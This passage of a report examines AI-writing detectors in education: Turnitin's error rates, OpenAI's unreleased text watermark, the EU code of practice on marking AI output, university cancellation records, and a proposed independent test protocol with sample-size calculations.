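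The market probably also attracts students who haven't cheated. Moorhouse and Jia attribute demand partly to anxiety about false flags and unclear rules, and students who can't see the official score have no other way to check it. Moorhouse and Jia report that students now treat revision mainly as a way to lower the score, sometimes by deliberately adding grammatical mistakes. They want detector companies to find the sellers and cut off their access. Turnitin could presumably look for accounts that submit unusually many unrelated essays, but sellers could make this harder by using several accounts.

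### OpenAI's unreleased watermark

OpenAI did not release its watermark detector at all. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Daily Nous quoted in 2024, people at the company had debated the project for roughly two years, and it had been ready for about a year. One person familiar with the project said that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button."

The reported effectiveness of 99.9% depended on having "enough" new text from ChatGPT and came without a separate false positive rate. A school would need to know that rate and the length of text required before relying on the detector.

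OpenAI also had to decide who should get the detector. Limiting it to a few people would not have helped most teachers, but giving it to everyone might have let somebody work out how the watermark worked and remove or forge it. Pang and colleagues' experiments suggest that keeping the detector private would have protected the watermark mainly against forgery, since paraphrasing removes many watermarks without access to a detector.

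The company also had a commercial reason to wait. Its surveys found that people favoured releasing the technology by four to one, but nearly 30% of the ChatGPT users it asked said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival didn't. People often don't do what they say in surveys, so the actual drop in use might be much smaller. Still, a company that was alone in adding watermarks would risk losing customers to its rivals. A reader of Daily Nous pointed out that these customers might be people who weren't cheating, but whose good work would lose value if readers knew that AI had helped to write it.

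OpenAI has since signed a European code that requires text watermarks. ChatGPT's text may not yet carry one, and OpenAI may not use the system it had ready in 2024. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026), Google names OpenAI as one of the companies it works with to promote trust in online content, but that work may not involve text. Outsiders could look for a watermark by querying ChatGPT and analysing its answers, as Gloaguen and colleagues did with several services. If they found one, they would still need access to OpenAI's detector to measure its error rates.

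### The European code of practice

A law that applies to every company weakens the commercial argument against watermarks. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires companies that offer generative AI in the EU to mark its output so that software can recognise it. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how to do this. Signing the code is voluntary, but according to the European Commission, companies that don't sign must still show the authorities that their own methods are adequate.

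The code is too new to have produced any results. According to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), it came out on 10 June 2026, and the duty to mark took effect on 2 August for new systems. Systems already on the market, including most chatbots students had been using, had until 2 December to comply.

For plain text, the code requires a watermark in anything longer than 200 tokens, or very roughly 150 words, so nearly every essay would be long enough. Word documents and PDFs must also carry digitally signed information about their origin, but that information is lost if a student pastes the text into a new file. Bontcheva and colleagues accept that a watermark may be less reliable in short texts. A public signature of the kind that Fairoze and colleagues tested could not meet the 200-token requirement on its own, because one signature took up about 1,000 tokens.

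Companies must provide a free detector for the marks they add. A company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make many requests, if the service is expensive to run. However, Bontcheva and colleagues allow companies to restrict the detector for plain-text watermarks to verified experts.

| User | Access to watermark checks on plain text | Cost | Number of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
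| General public | The company may refuse it for now | Free, except for heavy users of small services | The company may set a limit |
| Independent researchers, schools and universities, media | The company must allow it, after checks on the user | Free | Unlimited |
| Supervisory authorities | The company must allow it | Free | Unlimited |

This arrangement addresses the problem that a tester needs far more queries than an evader. A researcher can run thousands of human-written texts through the detector, while an ordinary user may get few answers or none. It resembles the tiered access that Leibowicz and colleagues proposed for detectors of synthetic images and video, but Bontcheva and colleagues give a different reason for the restriction: the risk of misleading results for plain text, rather than the risk of evasion. Companies must lift the restriction once more reliable methods are in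 general use.

Verifying users is likely to be the weak point. Schools and universities are among the users with unlimited access, and resellers appear to obtain Turnitin reports through accounts at such institutions. A seller with a verified account could offer watermark checks the same way. Students may find it no easier to see their results than with Turnitin.

The code also encourages companies to limit how fast users can submit queries, and it requires them to protect the detector where uncontrolled access could compromise the watermark. But they must delete submitted texts immediately after checking them. This protects confidential essays but makes it harder to recognise someone revising a text to evade detection, because the company can't keep drafts to compare. It may keep minimal data for a limited time to prevent abuse. A short fingerprint of each text might fall within that exception,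 but the code doesn't specify whether it does.

Two other rules would help a student who appeals. A user can ask for a signed record of a result, with the time, the detector used and a code computed from the exact text. A company that replaces its detector must make sure the new one detects at least as well and still recognises text with the old mark. Turnitin's customers have no such protection when an update changes a score.

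Under the code, companies may also offer "forensic detection", which means recognising their own AI's output after somebody has removed the mark. Turnitin and Pangram attempt a similar task for text from many companies' models. Bontcheva and colleagues made forensic detection optional because they judged that no such method was mature enough to meet the law's quality requirements. Their judgement is a reason for caution about classifiers, but it covers images and sound as well as text, and they give no error rates to support it.

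The companies also do most of the testing themselves. They may use internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist, and they don't have to involve outside experts. They must measure error rates on varied texts, as far as possible ones not used in development, and check whether the watermark survives paraphrasing, repeated translation and the substitution of look-alike letters. But the code sets no maximum error rate, and it requires companies to report their measurements but not to publish them. The free access for researchers is therefore the most useful part for outsiders, because it lets them make their own measurements without waiting for the companies' results.

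A school's overall false positive rate will also depend on how many detectors it uses. If it doesn't know which chatbot a student might have used, it may have to check the essay with every company's detector. With ten independent detectors, each with a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 1% of human-written essays would receive at least one false flag. If each detector's rate were 1%, nearly 10% would. By 2 February 2027, companies must adopt a way to make their detectors work together. One option is a public signpost in the text that shows which detector to use, which would avoid most of the extra false flags. Another is to send each query to several detectors, which would be more convenient for the school but wouldn't reduce the false flags unless the detectors used stricter thresholds.

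By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the part of the code that covers marking and detection, according to the European Commission (2026). They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI are not on the list, but the law still applies to any services they offer in the EU. Companies that sell detectors may sign too, but Turnitin, GPTZero and Pangram haven't.

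Signatories also promise not to offer or advertise tools for evading the marks. This won't stop independent makers of humanizers, and a student can still use an older model on a private computer. The European duty doesn't cover services sold only outside the EU. California's AI Transparency Act, as passed in 2024, also requires large providers to offer free detection tools, but only for images, video and audio, so it doesn't help American schools check essays.

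### What university records show

The best-known figure from a university that stopped using Turnitin's detector is Vanderbilt's estimate of 750 false positives a year, which GradPilot's *How Universities Buy Turnitin and AI Detection Tools* reports. Vanderbilt got this figure by multiplying 75,000 papers by Turnitin's own claimed error rate of 1%, not by counting wrongly flagged students, so it can't be evidence for or against that rate.

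Washington State University made a similar calculation. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software*, a memo sent to instructors on 11 February 2026, the university's vice provost, Davis (2026), explains why the university had ended its Turnitin contract. It had used Turnitin on 148,547 assessments in the autumn of 2024. At a false positive rate of 1%, Davis writes, Turnitin had probably flagged almost 1,485 of them as AI-generated when they weren't.

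Davis's figure of 1,485 is almost certainly too high if Turnitin's claim of a false positive rate below 1% is correct. That rate applies only to human-written work, but Davis multiplied it by all the assessments. If AI wrote a fifth of them, a rate of 1% would produce about 1,190 false flags. Some of the assessments may also have been too short for the detector to score. If the true rate is higher than Turnitin claims, 1,485 could be too low. The university's own figures can't show whether the estimate is too high or too low.

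The calculation shows that a small error rate can affect many people at a large university. That is a good reason to ask for stronger evidence before using the detector, but the calculation depends on an error rate that someone else must have measured.

Washington State University's hearing records come from real cases, so they look more like a test of the detector. Between 2023 and 2025, 33% of the hearing board's cases about inappropriate AI use ended in a finding of "not responsible". Davis says this was because the detector's result was the only evidence. The university doesn't allow instructors to rely on a detector alone.

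Suppose the board heard 90 cases, and in 30 of them the instructor brought nothing but a Turnitin score. The board would have to dismiss those 30 whether AI or the students had written the essays. The resulting 33% rate therefore shows how often instructors brought too little evidence, not how often the detector was wrong. The remaining 67% don't confirm the detector's accuracy either, because the memo doesn't give their outcomes or describe the other evidence the board considered.

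The cases aren't a random sample of flagged essays. A case normally reaches a board only after an instructor decides to pursue it, and students who admit using AI may never have a hearing. The records also omit flags that instructors ignored and AI-written essays that the detector missed. To estimate the false positive rate, the university would need to know how many human-written essays it had checked and how many of those the detector had flagged.

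A detector can also correctly flag AI text from a student who did nothing wrong. In a public Q&A that Turnitin (2025) held in November and December, Mary Beth Kwase, a composition teacher, described an essay that scored 100% AI. The student had used the AI assistant in Clarity, Turnitin's writing tool, with Kwase's permission. Gailene Nelson, a product director at Turnitin, replied that her team was looking for a way to separate the assistant's contribution from other AI text. A hearing board would probably find this student not responsible, but the flag was correct if the assistant wrote the sentences.

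Another case from the Q&A looks more like a real false positive, because the teacher had watched the child write. The teacher, whom Turnitin's staff call Amy, had given the child sentence starters and individual help. The first two submissions were clear, but the third scored 26%, and the detector had highlighted the parts Amy helped to write. If Amy's account is accurate, the detector mistook a teacher's phrasing for a chatbot's. Such cases can reveal weaknesses but can't provide an error rate, because teachers are much more likely to report a surprising flag than a correct result.

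Records from Australia have similar problems. According to Y94, internal documents show that the Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 alleged misconduct cases in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI. A deputy vice-chancellor called these figures "substantially overstated" and said the university had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation. It later stopped using Turnitin's detector. The quarter isn't comparable with Washington State's third, which is a share of only the AI cases that reached a hearing. A university that required stronger evidence would also dismiss more cases, even with the same detector and students.

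Court cases have the same limitation. Mondaq's *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education* describes a student who successfully sued Adelphi University, which had accused him of using AI after Turnitin gave his essay a score of 100%. A ruling like this can show that a university treated a student unfairly, but not how often the detector is wrong, because it involves only one essay.

### Reasons for switching the detector off

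Several universities have stopped using Turnitin's detector or never turned it on, but most of the reasons they give don't come from their own tests. The University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) cites published research, including the early studies by Weber-Wulff, Perkins and Sadasivan and their colleagues, which provide little evidence about Turnitin's current detector. Davis points to six other universities that have banned the detector's use in misconduct cases. Because universities read the same studies and take guidance from one another's decisions, the number that have switched the detector off is weaker evidence about its accuracy than it seems.

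Universities have also dropped Turnitin's detector for reasons besides accuracy. Capilano University's *Turnitin access ends April 30th* (2026) says that budget cuts led to a review in which the university decided to drop Turnitin entirely, though it also mentions privacy, equity and effectiveness. Colorado State University's *Why you can’t find Turnitin’s AI Writing Detection tool* objects that nobody can compare a flagged passage with a source, as they can with copied text. Colorado State also complained that it couldn't turn the score off, but Turnitin has since let administrators do so.

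One reason in Washington State's memo follows directly from Turnitin's access policy. Davis writes that students can't raise a possible problem themselves because they can't see the score before their instructor does. Showing the score before the deadline would let evaders test drafts against the detector, but Turnitin could show it to the student and instructor at the same time, after the final version is handed in. The student could then respond early but couldn't use the score to change that essay. Turnitin would lose some secrecy, since students could compare results and learn what tends to pass, though they can already do this when teachers share reports.

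Some instructors at Washington State objected to losing the detector. In *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, a post on the faculty senate's forum, they point out that the university had already banned using a score as the only evidence. They had used scores as a reason to look more closely, for instance by comparing an essay with the student's earlier work. They also ask how the university measured the student distress described in the memo. The published response says that complaints reach the university's Center for Community Standards but gives no numbers. It adds that instructors generally don't rely on the detector alone, which could still be true if the hearings where they had done so were exceptions.

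Cancelling the contract doesn't stop false accusations, because instructors can still suspect students from their own reading. Davis acknowledges this and cites a study in which even people with experience of AI writing had false positive rates of 4% or more. The university therefore doesn't accept suspicion alone as proof either. It has told instructors to redesign their assignments, but those who teach writing-heavy online courses replied that they can't easily move the work into a supervised room.

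## What a convincing test would have to include

A convincing test needs essays whose origin is known. Washington State University's records couldn't show how often Turnitin's detector was wrong, because nobody knew for certain who had written the essays. The test also needs enough essays to measure small error rates, and people who try hard to evade the detector. Finally, it has to keep the detector secret, or a company like Turnitin will probably refuse to take part.

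### Who holds the essays and who holds the detector

An independent body, such as a standards agency or a group of universities, should collect the essays and keep them private. To keep its detector private too, the company supplies a locked copy, which the independent body runs on computers with no network connection and then deletes, much as in existing sealed tests. The company can't tune the detector to the essays because it never sees them, and the test gives people trying to evade the detector no chance to query it.

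The usual alternative to independent testing is that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, said this about AI testing in general at a workshop covered in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

A company could supply a different version of its detector from the one it sells. To check, the independent body can run 300 spare essays through both the locked copy and ordinary university accounts, then compare the scores. If all 300 match, it can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of scores differ. Those essays can't be used in the test itself because the company will have seen them.

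If a company won't hand over even a locked copy, the independent body could submit all the essays through ordinary accounts, mixed in with normal coursework. This tests the real product, but the essays can't be reused once the company has received them. Replacing them is expensive when the detector changes several times a year.

Each version of a detector should be scored only once. *StylOch at PAN* (2025), by a team in that year's contest, explains that entrants couldn't read one set of texts but could use their scores on it to choose between classifiers. That is fine for practice, but if the final results came from the same texts, they would make a detector look better than it is.

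Before the test begins, the company should sign a contract that lets the independent body publish whatever it finds. The company may point out factual mistakes, but it can't block publication or withdraw after seeing the results. Otherwise universities would mostly hear about tests in which the detector did well.

### Rules to fix before the run

The threshold matters most. The company should test the detector at the threshold it ships with, or name in advance the threshold it expects to keep the false positive rate within the limit a university's policy allows. Nobody may change the threshold after seeing the scores.

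Medical researchers have measured what happens without this rule. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* combined data on 44,503 people from 100 studies of a depression questionnaire. The cut-off that worked best in a study's sample often differed from the best one for the whole population, and choosing it exaggerated the questionnaire's accuracy.

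A detector's threshold should be set on different texts from the ones used to test it. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) set new thresholds on the same 92 human-written texts it used for the test, because Binoculars' official threshold had flagged almost no AI text in the development data. The paper acknowledges that its results don't describe how the detectors would perform in use. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of detectors for Kazakh, used a better method. It set each threshold to give 1% false positives on one collection of human-written passages, then applied that threshold unchanged to another collection.

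The testers also have to decide in advance how to count "mixed" labels, because a company that could choose afterwards would choose the count that favoured its detector. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Pangram labelled at most 0.1% of the essays from before ChatGPT "AI" in any year, but it labelled 1.4% to 2.8% either "AI" or "mixed".

The test should use files in the form that students hand in, with cleaned copies as a separate comparison, because cleaning can change the labels. The same researchers removed headers, essay questions and file-conversion marks before relying on the scores, and this changed the labels of 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to non-AI.

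Some detectors don't score every text. The Decoder reports that Originality often returned no score for very short ones. A detector that can skip difficult essays will look more accurate than one that has to score them all, so the results should include the number of unscored texts in each group.

The *STARD 2015* checklist sets out 30 items that every report on the accuracy of a medical test should include. According to *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts*, these items cover the test's intended use, its cut-offs, missing data, confidence intervals, and whether the people reading the results knew the right answers. Nearly all of this applies directly to detectors.

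### Essays that people wrote

Feizi told The Washington Post that a fair analysis should use real student essays on different topics and in different styles, and report failures for each subgroup as well as overall. A convincing test needs to draw these essays from both pre-2022 archives and new supervised writing sessions.

Archives are large and cheap. The Hechinger Report describes one of 13,121 argumentative essays that American school students wrote between 2015 and 2019 for state exams and classroom assessments. If a detector flagged none of them, its false positive rate on such essays would be at most about 0.02%. However, the essays were collected to help develop automated marking, so detector companies may already have copies. Universities' unpublished archives would be safer, unless the detector company already holds them, as Turnitin may.

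A test that uses old texts still has to check them. Epoch AI compared each of its human-written passages with an archived copy of the original source. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* reports defects in some of its archived passages, and automatic filters missed most of them. But the defects didn't explain all the false flags, since one detector flagged 28 of the 33 sound passages.

Essays from supervised sessions show how people write now, and the supervisor knows who wrote each one. Hao (2026) argues in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* that error rates measured in such sessions are more trustworthy, because the questions and time are fixed and many genuine human answers are available. Hao works at ETS, which runs the GRE, a graduate school admissions test. A keystroke log can add evidence that the student composed the text instead of copying it from memory or a hidden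 phone.

An essay written in an hour without sources isn't typical coursework, and supervision itself can change results. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) cites a review of 49 studies in which people scored 0.20 standard deviations higher on ability tests without supervision, mostly where they could look up the answers. The review wasn't about writing style, but it is a reason not to assume supervised and unsupervised work are interchangeable.

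Archived exam essays can connect archived coursework with new supervised essays. Suppose a detector flags 0.2% of archived coursework, 0.3% of archived exam essays and 0.3% of new supervised essays. Students' writing then doesn't seem to have changed in a way that affects the detector, and the archived coursework is a reasonable guide to today's coursework. If the rate for new supervised essays were 1.5%, the archive would be out of date. About 1,000 essays of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large.

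The essays should vary in subject and length, and their writers should have different first languages. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) reports that a single threshold gave very different false positive rates for different kinds of text, and concludes that a group such as non-native writers needs its own test. The test should also include autistic students. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes anecdotal evidence that both people and detectors mistake their writing for AI, but this evidence can't show how often it happens.

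A convincing test would have all groups answer the same questions. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) compared non-native writers' English-test essays, taken from a Chinese educational forum, with essays by American eighth-graders. The two groups differed in age and task as well as first language, so the study can't show how much of the gap in false flags was due to language. The admissions study made a better comparison because all applicants answered the same questions. It found no evidence that GPTZero falsely flagged international applicants, or those who had taken an English test, more often than others.

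*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) proposes a similar audit by first language, degree programme, year of study and type of assignment, and recommends a separate threshold for each group. Separate thresholds are sensible for different types of assignment. They are awkward for different groups of students, because two students with the same score would be treated differently and the university would have to record everyone's first language. If a detector fails for one group of students, it would be fairer to raise the threshold for everybody or to stop using the detector on that type of assignment.

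### How many essays

If a detector flags none of 300 human-written essays, we can be 95% confident that its false positive rate is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 essays with no false flags, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes 30,000. Each limit is three divided by the number of essays. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that doctors use the same rule, with the number of patients, for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

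Many tests are far smaller. *What exam scores can and cannot prove* mentions a 2026 comparison of four detectors on 160 documents, only 40 of them human-written. Even if a detector wrongly flagged none of those 40, its true false positive rate could plausibly be 7%.

Good detectors can also fail a test that requires a perfect result. A detector whose true rate is half the limit would have only a 22% chance of passing without a flag. Allowing a few flags makes the test fairer but requires more essays, and the testers must choose the number allowed in advance.

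| False positive rate to rule out | No flags allowed | Up to 3 flags | Up to 10 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 essays | 775 | 1,700 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 7,750 | 17,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 77,500 | 170,000 |
| Chance of passing if the true rate is half the limit | 22% | 46% | 77% |

In proposing the 0.01% limit, Feizi argued that nobody would accept a self-driving car that crashed 4% or even 1% of the time. The comparison is loose, since a university can investigate a flag before anyone is harmed, but there is a good case for a strict limit because students hand in many essays. Over 40 essays, a student who never uses AI has a 33% chance of at least one false flag if the rate is 1%, about 4% if it is 0.1%, and 0.4% if it is 0.01%. (This assumes that the flags are independent.)

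Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* gives an overall false positive rate of about 1 in 10,000, sometimes a bit higher or lower, which is almost exactly Feizi's limit. Outside tests have been too small to confirm or refute this. Even if the claim is true, a test on 30,000 essays would probably produce a few false positives, since a detector with a true rate of exactly 0.01% has only a 5% chance of producing none. A detector would need a rate well below the limit to pass reliably.

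These numbers assume one essay per author. If each author contributes $m$ essays, and the results for essays by the same author have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ essays are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

essays by different people. With five essays each and a correlation of 0.5, 3,000 essays count as only 1,000.

The admissions study gives a rough idea of the real correlation, because each applicant submitted at least five essays. Among those from 2022, Pangram labelled 2.8% of essays "AI" or "mixed", and 11.9% of applicants had at least one such essay. If the labels were independent, about 13% of applicants would have had one. If the same few applicants had been flagged every time, the figure would have been close to 2.8%. So false flags were spread widely over the applicants, and the correlation was probably below 0.1. That is reassuring for students who worry about repeated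 accusations, but the correlation might be higher for assignments that are more alike, so one essay per author remains the safest choice.

Each group also needs its own sample. A clean result for 30,000 essays would be weak evidence about autistic students if they wrote only 50 of them. With 775 essays per group and no more than three flagged in each, the test could rule out a flag rate of 1% or higher in every group. Comparing groups would take about 2,300 essays from each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 1% and 2%.

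No sample can guarantee a low false-positive rate for every individual. Garland applies the total variation bound to a single student's writing. If the total variation distance between that student's writing and a model's is 0.05, a detector that wrongly flags the student at most 1% of the time can catch at most 6% of the model's essays.

Garland's example for a whole university is less convincing. If 10% of students wrote that much like a model, a detector that catches 80% of AI essays would have to flag at least 7.5% of all human-written ones. Garland says the 10% is only illustrative but calls it plausible, partly because of the high error rates that Liang and colleagues found in 2023. GPTZero gave its strictest label to only 0.1% to 0.3% of the admissions essays written before ChatGPT. If it catches 80% of AI-written admissions essays under that label, at most 0.4% of those applicants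 can have written that much like a model. The theorem still holds, but the problem seems to affect far fewer people than the example suggests.

### Essays that AI wrote or edited

The AI-written essays should come from the models students are using at the time of the test, including at least one released after the company finished its detector. Hao trained a separate detector on essays from each of several OpenAI models, and each detector did very well on essays from the model it was trained on. A test limited to models the company has already trained its detector on would cover only this easy case.

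The prompt used to generate a text also affects whether it is detected. Pangram caught all 297 of Epoch AI's AI-written passages when the prompt was a plain request of a few words, but it missed 10% when the prompt included five passages by an author and asked for the same style. Students can easily supply five of their own old essays, so the test should include both kinds of prompt. NIST's *GenAI Text Challenge Evaluation Plan* makes prompt writing a separate role for contestants, which is a good way to find prompts the organisers wouldn't think of.

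With about 400 essays for each model and type of prompt, a test would measure the detection rate to within five percentage points. Epoch AI had only 33 passages for each combination of genre and model, so Pangram's true miss rate on Gemini's scientific passages could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds.

Essays written partly by a person and partly by AI are harder to prepare, because the testers need to know who wrote which sentence. Volunteers could write in an editor that records their typing and everything they paste from a chatbot. The results should show how often the detector flags essays that are, for example, 10%, 25%, 50% and 75% AI-written. Hao writes that no generally applicable method can reliably identify mixed texts, so a single detection rate for all "AI essays" would hide the detector's weakest results.

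For edited essays, the testers should report results separately for each kind of help (corrected spelling and grammar, polished sentences, and translation of the student's own draft), so that a school can find the figure that fits its own rules. They should score every essay before and after the editing to see which flags the editing caused. They shouldn't decide whether those flags are errors, because that depends on what a school allows, as it does for the rewritten abstracts that Karr and colleagues tested.

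### Letting evaders try

The test should measure how much access to a detector helps an evader, which can't be done with fixed paraphrases. The independent body should give each volunteer an AI-written essay to reword, and randomly assign volunteers to groups that may check their text against the locked copy 0, 1, 5 or 20 times. Another group should have no access to the locked copy but be free to practise on open detectors as often as it likes.

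Volunteers who can't check their essays against the detector must reword them too. Otherwise the test would not separate the effect of feedback from the effect of rewording. Volunteers who can check their essays should see exactly what a customer would see, whether that is a score, a label or highlighted sentences. They could earn a bonus if their final essay passes both the detector and a teacher, since students have to satisfy both.

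A test should include both volunteers and automated rewriters. With about 100 volunteers per group, it would have an 80% chance of distinguishing a detection rate of 60% from one of 40%. Automated rewriters can handle many more essays and reword the same essay under every condition, which removes chance differences between essays. But they may miss tricks that people would use, and this year's best rewriter may be weak next year.

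People also need to judge the quality of the rewording. Teachers should check whether each essay has kept its meaning and facts, grade it, and only then say whether they suspect AI, because suspicion could affect the grade. In the admissions study, five officers gave lower quality ratings to essays they thought were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for other measures of quality. One officer also gave nearly every essay the same AI rating. Each essay should therefore have several judges, who don't know its origin and see human-written essays mixed in.

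The main result is a curve showing the detection rate for each number of checks. A second curve should show how many evaders produced an essay that passed the detector and the teachers would accept. If 20 checks cut detection from 90% to 30%, but most of the essays that pass are nonsense, access to the detector is less dangerous than the first curve suggests.

The table gives some invented results and what each would mean for a company deciding whether to let the public query its detector.

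| Detection after 0, 1, 5 and 20 checks | After practice on open detectors | What it would imply |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 88%, 85% | 87% | Public checks would do little harm |
| 90%, 89%, 87%, 40% | 86% | Five checks per essay are fairly safe, but 20 are not |
| 90%, 70%, 40%, 10% | 86% | The company has a good reason to refuse public checks |
| 90%, 70%, 40%, 10% | 15% | Refusing public checks gives little protection, because evaders can practise elsewhere |
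| 20%, 18%, 15%, 10% | 15% | The detector fails against rewording even when it is secret |

Cheng and colleagues' results for open research detectors look most like the last two rows. Nobody has published such a curve for Turnitin, so its refusal to let students see their scores could be well justified or almost pointless.

A flat curve up to 20 checks wouldn't show that publishing the detector's weights is safe. The maker of a humanizer could run a published copy millions of times and train a rewriting model against it. To test for that, the independent body would need to give another group unlimited use of the locked copy on its own computers.

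### Ways to grant access

| Arrangement | What testers get | What evaders get | Whom the public has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Unlimited tests of a fixed version | Unlimited private practice | Almost nobody, since anyone can repeat a test |
| Rationed public use | A few queries each | Enough checks to help with one essay | The company, to offer the public the same detector as schools |
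| Vetted researchers | Thousands of queries, on questions they choose | Nothing, unless an account leaks | The researchers and whoever selects them |
| Sealed tests | Precise answers to questions fixed in advance | Only the published results | The independent body |

Open release is the best arrangement for testers. The developers of the detector Binoculars claimed that it caught over 90% of AI text with a false positive rate of 0.01%. Because anyone can download it, the Mozilla Foundation could test that claim without asking permission, using a public collection that contains 990,000 human-written texts. At the claimed rate, Binoculars would falsely flag about 99 of them. But people trying to evade detection get the same unlimited access, which is far more useful to them when a detector is used to decide misconduct cases.

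Giving each member of the public a limited number of checks is much less helpful to testers than it looks. Testers could combine their checks, for instance by having 3,000 people each submit one old essay. The organisers would have to register the essays beforehand, because people are more likely to report a wrongly flagged essay than a correct result. But people trying to evade detection can also get more checks by opening several accounts. A public classifier would therefore need at least the identity checks and monitoring for unusual use that Pang and colleagues recommend for watermark checkers.

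Pangram already offers something close to vetted access. In *390*, from the newsletter The Cheat Sheet, the company says it lets academics use its platform to test its accuracy, and that anyone can run a limited number of checks for free. Vetted researchers can investigate surprises, such as a high flag rate in one subject, which a sealed test doesn't allow once its plan is fixed. But the company can choose whom to admit and can withdraw access.

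Sealed tests are a good way to measure the figures a university needs before it buys a detector, because they protect both the essays and the detector. They are less good at finding problems that nobody thought to look for. A company unwilling to open its detector to the public could use sealed tests to measure the main error rates, and give vetted researchers access to look for failures that the next sealed test should measure.

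### Cost, leaks and updates

Collecting supervised essays would cost far more than scoring them. In the 2025 tests that The Decoder describes, Pangram cost an average of about two cents per correctly identified AI text, though long essays would cost more. If payment and supervision cost $50 per essay, 3,000 essays would cost $150,000 and 30,000 would cost $1.5 million. It therefore makes sense to use archived essays to check the 0.01% standard and a few thousand supervised ones to check whether results from the archive still apply to new writing.

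Small detector companies couldn't easily pay for a convincing test on their own, and a tester who depends on one company's money has a reason to please it. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for leading AI companies to pay into a common fund for independent assessments. Detector companies and the universities that buy from them could do the same, with an independent body deciding how to spend the money.

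Test essays could leak through the independent body's staff or a badly secured computer. To detect leaks, the body could hold some essays in reserve. If a new version of a detector does much better on the used essays than on the reserved ones, the used ones have probably leaked. The body can keep the essays secret while being open about its method. The UK AI Security Institute summarises a Canadian paper that argues for openness about a test's purpose and method while withholding material that could contaminate later tests.

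If essays have to be sent to the company's servers, it helps to have them deleted after analysis. Pangram says that universities can have this done automatically. Outsiders can't easily check that a company has deleted the essays, so the independent body should still treat them as seen by the company.

Updates are a more serious problem, since organising a full test could take longer than a version stays on sale. But most of the work is in collecting essays, and the independent body can reuse them as long as the company never sees them and learns only rounded totals. It could test each new version within days on the same human-written essays and on essays from the newest language models. The evasion test is slower and might take place once a year. Published results should name the version tested and expire when the company replaces it, unless the new version has passed the quick test.

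### Who chooses the testers

Pangram's published list of outside evaluations of its detector includes a University of Maryland study done in collaboration with Pangram and Microsoft. The admissions study used free access from GPTZero, and its authors thank Alex Adam, who co-wrote GPTZero's account of its own benchmarking, for helpful conversations. None of this shows that the results are wrong. Researchers have to get access from somewhere, and these papers disclose the help they received.

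A company that chooses who can test its detector can keep unfavourable studies from being done. It can give free access to researchers it expects to be friendly, stop replying to critical ones and list the favourable results on its website, all without anyone falsifying anything. To prevent this, the independent body should publish its conditions for researchers, such as relevant experience and secure storage, and admit anyone who meets them. The company could object to an applicant who sells a rival detector or a humanizer, but the independent body would decide, and it would publish the number of refusals.

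### Whether any error rate makes a score proof

Some critics would say that even a perfect protocol tests the wrong thing. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) distinguishes classifying a text as machine-like from establishing which process produced it, and from certifying that a particular person wrote it under particular conditions. Garland concludes that detector scores should never be the sole evidence in misconduct cases, and *How Short Is Too Short?* gives the same advice for short texts.

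A detector's flag does not prove that a student used AI. In the earlier example of 10,000 essays, about 90% of the flags were correct, but the 1% false positive rate was an average over many students. If the detector flags half of the essays that a particular student writes without AI, the chance that AI wrote a flagged essay from that student is only 16%. A disciplinary panel can't tell from the score whether it is dealing with such a student.

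A school could ask the student to write more essays under supervision and run the detector on them, but even if it flagged none of 20, its false positive rate for that student could plausibly be as high as 14%. Drafts, a revision history or a conversation about the essay would reveal more about the student.

The error rates are still useful. Teachers will suspect some students with or without software, and a university has to decide whether a flag is a good enough reason to ask a student for drafts. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, it would ask for drafts of about ten in every 100,000 honestly written essays. At 1%, it would ask for drafts of about 1,000, and many of those students would have kept none.
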